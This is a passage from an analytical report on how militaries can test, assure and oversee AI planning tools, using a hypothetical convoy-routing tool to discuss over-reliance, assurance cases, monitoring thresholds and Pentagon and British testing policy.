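The result about feedback is more worrying for planning, because a staff gets no feedback on the routes it rejects. Officers who use the convoy tool should learn how far to trust its travel times, but little about how far to trust its ranking of routes.

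### Confidence figures and explanations

Researchers have tried several ways of improving reliance, but mostly on novices. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

Displaying the tool's confidence could help the commander see which plans are doubtful and check them more carefully. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when those answers express uncertainty in the first person. But a commander also needs to rely on the tool when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received advice on logic questions and on estimating numbers from images. The experiment tested highlighting the words about which the model was uncertain, showing a permanent warning, and giving advice that only implied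 the answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

Over-reliance can fall while decisions get worse. Suppose a warning makes the 95% reviewer more suspicious of everything, and he or she now accepts 80% of both right and wrong recommendations. Over-reliance drops from 95% to 80%, but total mistakes rise from 14 to 26 because the reviewer now rejects 18 good plans.

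Raees and Papangelis list displaying uncertainty among the methods that had no effect, although they cite only one study for this. Displayed figures probably help only if they reliably distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, which they hardly did in the tests on software fixes.

Explanations often fail to help people judge whether to rely on an AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance was lower when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim. Raees and Papangelis found no effect from explanations that give similar examples or list the most influential features, but a positive effect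 from deductive explanations, which argue from premises to the answer.

These results make sense if an explanation helps mainly by making errors easier to find. A commander who reads "Route A relies on an engineer's report that is three days old" can check by radio whether the report is still accurate, but "Route A offers the best balance of speed and risk" could accompany a good plan or a terrible one.

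### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own judgement. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that improved reliance, along with getting a second opinion. Cognitive forcing takes more effort, and users tend to like it less.

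Judging before seeing the advice is not enough by itself. Participants in both aircraft experiments and in Jones and colleagues' study answered before they received any advice, and many still gave up correct answers. These experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether judging first helped. An officer who has committed to a route may also defend it against a better one.

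Making the staff write a full plan by hand before they see the tool's would defeat the purpose of a planning tool. Having the commander judge the situation first takes less work. Karen Feigh's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested something close to this in Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Some went straight to six charts of the proposed landing path. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A further group also answered a question about each of these. Everyone then made a judgement, saw the AI's verdict and made the final decision.

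The experiment had two phases, with 90 people recruited online for each. In the first, the AI always judged the landing path correctly. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that the researchers didn't reveal. Participants who saw the background information made better judgements before and after seeing the AI's answer, and were better at recognising where the AI went wrong. At the National Academies workshop in 2022, Feigh reported that people also trusted the AI less as they learned more about the situation. Lower trust is an improvement if the AI is wrong 40% of the time, but would be a loss if it were always right.

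The participants were not space engineers and had no time limit. Each phase had six versions of the task, with only about 15 people per version. The idea is still attractive for the convoy because it would take only a minute or two. Before showing any routes, the software could display last night's rainfall, the river level and the date of the engineer's report, and ask the commander how old the report is.

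### Training on known failures

Officers should probably learn where their tool fails, though there is little direct evidence that such training helps. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't establish one. In the study by Jones and colleagues, which comes closer to an experimental test, feedback on the model's mistakes sharply reduced reliance on the bad adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course might backfire if moderate familiarity makes people more willing to follow AI, but their study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

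Practice with a reliable tool may also lead officers to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If 3% of a tool's plans are bad, an officer who reviews 20 of them has a 54% chance of never seeing a bad one.

Instructors can plant faulty plans in exercises and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed. This gives officers feedback that real operations rarely provide, and it measures over-reliance directly. About 80 planted faults, spread across a staff, are enough to estimate an over-reliance rate of 30% to within ten percentage points. The earlier comparison of AI and human planners had to use invented figures for how many bad plans reviewers miss. A ministry could replace them with measurements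 from its own exercises at modest cost.

The planted faults must resemble the tool's real ones, which an update can change. Officers trained to look for damaged bridges might then pay too little attention to a new problem with fords. Instructors also need to include plenty of good plans and count how many the officers reject, or they may train them to reject everything.

### The Pentagon's trust center

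In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to work on such problems. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* quotes Kim Sablon, the official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, who said the Pentagon was "taking some critical steps" on the balance of roles between people and machines. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues write in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that an Army behavioural laboratory was assigned to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in armament systems that use AI.

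The center's main public product appears to be a guidebook published in April 2025. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) describes it as a set of recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, emphasizing the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. Companion guides cover designing human-machine teams and including people in test plans. It is unclear whether the center still operates.

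The emphasis on weapons limits how much of this advice a planning staff can use. The general parts on measuring trust probably carry over. But a test of whether an operator should let a weapon engage one object doesn't measure whether a commander can find the weak assumption in a plan with dozens of parts. To measure that, testers would need to give commanders real plans with known faults.

### Time pressure and the Iran campaign

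All these remedies take time, which commanders may not have. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, none of them a serving commander. They include Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

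The witnesses' warning is logically correct, since the reviewer who accepts 95% of everything also gives human approval. The public evidence doesn't show whether American officers approved targets this way in Iran. Admiral Cooper's statement that humans make the final decisions doesn't specify how long those people had or how often they said no. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that leaders of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear picture of how AI was being used early in the war, and that its chairman said he wasn't looking for that level of detail.

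Staffs that use AI may have too few reviewers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before the war to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. Many of those two thousand were presumably moving data around, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. However, Kahn and colleagues think the best-known story of rushed approval, in which Israeli operators had only seconds to assess AI-generated targets in Gaza, was probably wrong. They attribute the controversial results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

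These accounts concern target selection, which is a different task from drafting courses of action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) discusses both as forms of decision support but treats target nomination separately. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that also lists mission planning and target selection separately as things to regulate. A target nomination is mainly a claim about one object, for example that a building is a barracks, and a large campaign can produce thousands of nominations. A commander normally chooses among two or three courses of action, each with many parts that the staff can check. Evidence of rushed targeting would therefore not show that commanders rush their choice of plans, although a tool that offers hundreds of options could create the same problem.

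Experiments have not shown how much time pressure matters for either task. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds cut the time limit from ten seconds to seven and also hid the aircraft better, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The result is also weak evidence about commanders who have an hour to decide.

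Faster drafting could leave more time for checking. If planning the convoy used to take the staff three hours and the tool takes one minute, the commander can spend half an hour examining Route A and still finish almost two and a half hours sooner. But if headquarters responds to the faster tool by giving the order at 11:45 instead of 9:00, the commander may have to send the trucks before the engineer answers the radio.

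## Building the case for operational use

Before any commander uses the convoy tool, somebody has to decide which jobs a staff may give it. That decision depends on the tool's record on past convoys, its failure rate, the calibration of its figures and how often officers catch its bad plans. An assurance case organizes this evidence into a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes these cases as a necessary part of assuring safety-critical systems in many fields, including car making.

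### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system, which is divided into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check. The smallest claims have evidence attached to them. The case also includes an argument for why the evidence supports each small claim and why the small claims together support the large one.

A good case also records doubts, which practitioners call defeaters. A reviewer may think a claim is false, perhaps because a convoy arrived two hours later than the tool predicted. The evidence may be poor, for instance if drivers filled in their arrival times from memory. Or the evidence may be sound but support a different claim, as when travel times from dry roads are used to support predictions for flooded ones. The team building the case can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or leave it in the case where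 the person approving the tool will see it.

These documents are long. The six published cases that Diemert and Weber collected averaged 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence and 99 doubts. The case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider lists 105 doubts, plus nine that its authors left as residual.

A long assurance case can still be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a long safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. Clifford's shipowner made the same mistake. The best protection is probably a reviewer whose job is to look for reasons to doubt the case and who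 doesn't work for the supplier or the program office.

### A case for the convoy tool

The main claim for the convoy tool might be:

*When version 4 of the tool recommends a route for a supply convoy of up to 30 trucks, the convoy can arrive by its deadline with the fuel it carries in at least 95% of cases, provided that engineers have inspected every bridge and ford on the route in the past 24 hours and the enemy does not interfere.*

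The claim doesn't cover ambushes or whether the route is the best one available, because the staff has too little evidence about either. It also doesn't cover Route A as it is today, because the engineer's report is three days old.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel times and fuel figures are accurate | Comparison of predictions with what past convoys recorded | Most past convoys drove on dry roads |
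| No recommended route crosses a bridge too weak for the trucks | Ordinary software compares each truck's weight with the latest load limit | The inspector may have made a mistake |
| The tool notices when an inspection is out of date | Tests on orders with altered dates | Someone may enter the wrong date |
| Officers catch most of the bad plans that remain | Exercises with planted faults | Real faults may look different |
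| The staff uses the version that testers examined | The headquarters runs its own copy and logs every change | Maps and reports still change daily |

Even if all five smaller claims are true, the main claim could be false. For example, refugees might fill the northern detour, and nothing in the table concerns traffic. A staff can look for such gaps by listing past convoy failures and checking whether the five claims cover the cause of each one. This method won't reveal causes that have never occurred.

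### Who accepts the remaining risk

Testers can describe the doubts that remain, but they shouldn't accept them on the commander's behalf. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly treats accountability for using an AI system as outside the testers' job, although their findings should help leaders make an informed choice. The safety evaluator, usually the test manager, issues the safety release that allows service members to take part in a test, and bases it on the assurance case and the test results.

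Under the Pentagon's system-safety rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks, while more senior acquisition officials decide whether to accept serious and high ones. These rules fit hazards such as a fuel leak better than bad advice such as a poor route, because the harm from bad advice depends on who follows it and where.

A sensible arrangement for the convoy tool would have two levels of authority. A senior logistics officer approves the tool for the uses that the main claim covers and accepts the doubts in the table. The convoy's commander then accepts the risk of a particular trip, and may add restrictions but not remove any. A commander who still wants Route A can choose it, but can't cite the tool's approval as a reason.

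### Putting a number on the case

After reading a case with 350 parts, someone may still be unsure how strongly to believe the main claim. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this confidence, and Diemert and Weber compare three.

The first, by Hobbs and Lloyd, uses ordinary probabilities. A reviewer assigns a probability to each piece of evidence, sets how much each smaller claim matters to the one above it, and adds an allowance for anything the argument has missed. Suppose the convoy claim needs all five smaller claims, the reviewer gives each a 95% chance of being true, their errors are independent, and there is a 5% allowance for gaps. The probability that the main claim is true is then

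0.95⁵ × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

This 74% is the reviewer's degree of belief in the claim that the success rate is at least 95%.

The second method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. The reviewer rates how acceptable a claim is and how firmly they hold that view, so they can record that a claim is probably fine but that they have seen very little evidence for it. The third, Certus, uses nine verbal levels, from "reject" to "certain", instead of numbers. It has rules for combining them, such as giving a claim the lowest level of any claim beneath it.

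Diemert and Weber estimate that assessing a case of about 350 parts takes 14 hours with Hobbs and Lloyd's method, 26 with the Dempster–Shafer method and 13 with Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed. They did not time reviewers but used a formula that assumes five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each judgement about the argument. The Dempster–Shafer estimate is the highest mainly because each piece of evidence needs two ratings and the formula allows five minutes for each. If the second rating took only 30 seconds, the total would fall to about 16 hours. All of these totals are small compared with the effort of testing a planning tool, so the time required seems a weak reason to avoid the methods.

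The comparison doesn't show whether the resulting number means anything. In a 2017 review, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed that the methods proposed by then could give implausible results, and found little evidence that the methods could be trusted. In the convoy example, a second reviewer who used 99% and 1% where the first used 95% and 5% would get 94% instead of 74%. Both sets of inputs are defensible guesses, and a commander who saw only the final figure wouldn't know that it depended on which guesses the reviewer had used.

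Defenders can fairly reply that a verdict of "adequate" rests on the same guesses and makes them even harder to see. Writing the numbers down shows reviewers where they disagree and which doubt to work on first. If confidence in the bridge data is only 70% and confidence in everything else is 95%, more tests of the fuel figures would be a waste of time. The numbers are therefore useful to the people who build and review the case, but it would be a mistake to show the total on the commander's screen, at least until someone has compared many such totals with what happened afterwards.

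### What official guidance asks for

The Pentagon's guidebook covers developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system. It also summarises the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which extend to operational testing with ordinary users in realistic conditions. The guidebook and the frameworks are both advice to test teams. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a separate manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

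Testers should measure average and worst-case performance separately, because an AI system can do well at two test points and fail badly between them. To find the worst cases, they should use each result to choose the next test. They should evaluate user training with representative service members rather than engineers or hand-picked crews. Contracts should give the government access to the model's training and test data, because standard contract language may not.

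The advice on metrics is much less specific.

| Subject | What the guidance names | What the program must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Standard measures, such as the share of correct answers | Which measure suits the mission, and the pass mark |
| Reliability | The need for new metrics | The metrics themselves |
| Robustness | Comparison of outputs before and after small changes in input | How much change is acceptable |
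| Operator trust | Measurement of trust against the system's performance | The scale and the acceptable mismatch |
| Decline after fielding | Continuous monitoring, with thresholds that trigger intervention | The thresholds |

Leaving much of this open is reasonable. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector. If its developers are rewarded only for catching attacks, they may produce one that catches nearly all of them but raises so many false alarms that nobody can use it. The right balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms depends on the mission, so one pass mark for every AI system would make little sense. But that doesn't explain why there is no pass mark for a common job such as planning a supply route, which thousands of users might do in much the same way. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that policy offices work with engineers to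 turn principles into performance figures that testers can assess.

Guidance is most limited for the newest tools. The guidebook describes testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy as a discipline" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions. Its standard accuracy measures work only when each answer is either right or wrong, so they can't be used to grade a course of action.

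Runtime assurance, a technique in the guidebook, would suit the convoy tool well. A monitor decides for each request whether to use the AI's answer or that of a simpler, more dependable system. It might check whether the request resembles the cases used in testing and whether a small change in the input would alter the answer. A request with recent inspections for every bridge could go to the language model, while one that relied on an old report could go to a route optimiser or an officer. Testers would then also have to check that the monitor recognises difficult cases and that the fallback can handle them. If the fallback is an officer, they must also check that he or she has time to take over.

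### Readiness levels

Defence buyers often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* points out that an AI system can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper proposes adding five criteria to the scale: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system must meet a minimum standard on each, so excellent data can't make up for untrained users.

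This checklist is useful, but it again leaves the thresholds for someone else to choose. Readiness levels also apply to a whole system, whereas an assurance case is made for a particular use. The convoy tool might be ready to calculate fuel but far from ready to choose a river crossing, so a single level for the whole tool would misstate its readiness for one of those tasks.

### The British approach

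The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in November 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply across defence, including to software that only gives advice. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval. JSP 936 doesn't set a general pass mark for planning tools either. Its main advantage over the American rules is that it clearly covers planning tools.

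### Does Directive 3000.09 leave a gap?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that American policy has a serious gap. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires officials to review a proposed autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that it has been tested in realistic conditions and that its operators can exercise judgement over the use of force. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. They think policymakers neglected such tools because a human still makes the decision, even though the software determines which options that human sees.

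The guidebook seems to contradict Rosen and Anderson-Samways, since it describes the directive's reviews as mandatory for all AI-enabled programs. But elsewhere it describes them as reviews for autonomous weapons. A guidebook for testers can't extend a directive to new kinds of system, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways are probably right about what the directive covers. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues for accrediting military AI by a statistical test "rooted in" the directive. This would be a reasonable use of the directive's approach, but it isn't evidence that the directive already applies to planning tools.

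The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply to planning tools, and so does the law of war when a plan involves force. But no rule requires a review before these tools are used, by someone with the power to refuse.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose updating the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that uses AI recommendations, and to require that operators carefully review every AI-generated target and that the system keep readable records of its reasoning. They also want these tools to undergo legal review as a "means or method of warfare". Most of this makes sense for targeting, although requiring careful review achieves little if the reviewer has only twenty seconds. A weapons-style legal review would be excessive for a program that routes water trucks. It would be better to base the level of review on how much harm a bad recommendation could do than on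 whether the software is part of a weapon.

### The assessment team that Congress ordered

Section 1533 of the *FY2026 NDAA*, "Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight" (U.S. Congress, 2025), orders the Pentagon to create a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to every "major" AI system.

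A major system must affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, have at least 500 Pentagon users a year, and support military operations, training, planning or other departmental work. Maven almost certainly qualifies. COA-GPT doesn't qualify while it remains a research testbed, and a convoy tool with 200 users wouldn't either, even if its errors could send convoys over weak bridges.

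| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the offices that lead on each kind of AI application |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing the major systems |

The Pentagon missed the first deadline. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported on 18 August that the Pentagon had not set up the team. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

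Even if carried out on schedule, the law would leave two problems. It doesn't require the Pentagon to stop using a system that does badly in its assessment, and it puts the head of the CDAO in charge of the team, although that office is also responsible for getting AI into use. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, said that independent assessment of companies' claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

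### Faster deadlines and fewer testers

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has sped up adoption. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading companies' models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the one-month target. The memorandum also made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not specify funding for it or an office to provide it.

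The offices that could do the work have shrunk. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Hegseth said a review had found redundant functions not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a larger cut, nearly 100 civilian posts, which is hard to reconcile with an office of 94. Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

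EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which covers a second GAO study, reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The division is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring. GAO had also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four had not identified their project's operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February, as GAO cautioned, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. But continuous monitoring is central to the CDAO's own test advice, so it is a bad sign that three project offices didn't know whether it would happen.

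### A staged path to use

A headquarters can expand its use of the tool in stages instead of either banning it or relying on it fully. It can widen the main claim of the assurance case only when a stage has produced evidence to support the wider claim.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | The tool plans past convoys from the reports available at the time | Error rates for times, fuel and ordinary routes |
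| Simulation | The tool faces floods, false reports and broken links | Behaviour in conditions too rare or dangerous to wait for |
| Shadow running | The tool plans live convoys, but nobody acts on its plans | Performance on today's roads, orders and data |
| Limited tasks | Officers use it for a few low-risk jobs | How people use it, and what happens when they do |
| Monitored use | More staffs use it, and testers track the results | Rare failures and gradual decline |
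| Retesting | Testers repeat earlier stages after each change | Whether the old evidence still applies |

Historical cases are easy to obtain, but the test set must not contain information from after the planning decision. If the packet for an old convoy includes a report that the bridge collapsed the next day, the tool will look better than it is. According to the guidebook, a test set too similar to the training data also can't show how a model handles new conditions.

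Simulation is better at exposing a tool's failures than at showing that it works. According to the guidebook, simulators that the Pentagon approved for older systems will probably need new approval for AI, and the CDAO considers current simulators not yet ready for realistic testing of AI-enabled systems.

Shadow running can check the tool's predictions only for the route the convoy takes. To check others, the headquarters could occasionally send an engineer with a loaded truck along a route that the tool recommended and the staff rejected. A dozen such drives wouldn't establish a failure rate, but they would provide some evidence about the rejected routes.

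The first live tasks should be ones where a mistake shows up quickly and does little harm. Fuel estimates are a good choice because drivers notice an error the same day and can carry spare fuel. The CDAO similarly recommends starting with a limited release or selected users.

Monitoring needs a rule that the staff sets in advance, or people will explain away each failure as bad luck. Suppose the case allows 5% of plans to fail. The staff could check plans in batches of 50 and suspend the tool if six or more in a batch fail. A tool that still fails 5% of the time would reach that limit in about 4% of batches, while one whose failure rate had risen to 15% would reach it in about 78%.

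When the model is replaced, the tool needs retesting, but not necessarily from the beginning. A well-built assurance case shows which evidence depends on the model. The program that compares truck weights with load limits is ordinary software, so its earlier tests still count if nobody has changed it. The tool's ability to notice an old inspection date does depend on the model, so it needs a new test.

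Some of this could fit within the Pentagon's 30 days. The historical and simulated cases can run overnight. A headquarters that sends out two convoys a day would collect 60 shadow plans in a month, just enough to support a 95% success rate if none of them fails. A month is therefore long enough to test planning for ordinary supply runs, but far too short for damaged bridges, which might come up only twice in that time.

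### Field early or test first?

People who want to field AI tools early argue that laboratories can't reproduce war. Real users give the tool orders that no tester would think of, and the enemy changes its behaviour before testers finish planning. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that in wartime an AI system without regular updates would become outdated, and that the enemy would corrupt it until it was worse than having no AI. Because updates might come within hours or days, he suggested moving some testing from central facilities to the units.

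Delaying use also carries a risk that test reports don't show. Staffs continue to plan by hand during testing, and people make mistakes too. The National Academies committee expected users to compare an AI tool with what they used before, and advised the Air Force to be guided by the precautionary principle without being hindered too much by it.

Critics of early fielding reply that nobody can fix a failure that nobody has noticed. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2024 evaluation in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. They say that the Pentagon has no independent way to find out whether the gap has closed, despite Maven's wartime use since then. Maven was fielded early and little was learned, at least in public, though this evidence concerns recognising objects, not drafting plans. Early failures can also put officers off a tool that later versions would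 have made useful. Units also can't do their own testing without people who know how. War on the Rocks (2025) published a warning that cutting human testers before reliable automated tools exist could leave the force with neither.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly users would notice a fault. Suppose a good convoy tool provides 1 unit of benefit a week, there is a 20% chance that the tool has a serious fault, and a faulty tool does 10 units of harm a week until someone notices. Testing would take ten weeks and find the fault. Fielding the tool immediately gains an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 units over those weeks. If users would notice the fault within a week, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, and early fielding is better. If they wouldn't notice for ten weeks, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 × 10 = 20 units, and the headquarters should test first.

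Users would notice wrong fuel figures within a day. They might not notice for months that the tool overrates the strength of damaged bridges, because most damaged bridges hold. The argument for fielding the tool early is therefore strong for fuel estimates but weak for bridge assessments, even within the same plan.

Shadow running weakens the argument further, since it provides much of the learning without the harm. But it doesn't show how officers behave when they depend on the tool, and it delays the benefit. For these reasons, a commander who is losing a war could reasonably skip it.

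The two sides also blame different delays. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the security approval needed to run a program on a military network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier has usually replaced the model. They would make provisional approval the default and monitor the software afterwards, while keeping a separate test of whether it does what the supplier claims. This seems right, because a planning tool can sit unused for a year while officials check its network security, and then go to commanders without anyone having checked the routes it plans.
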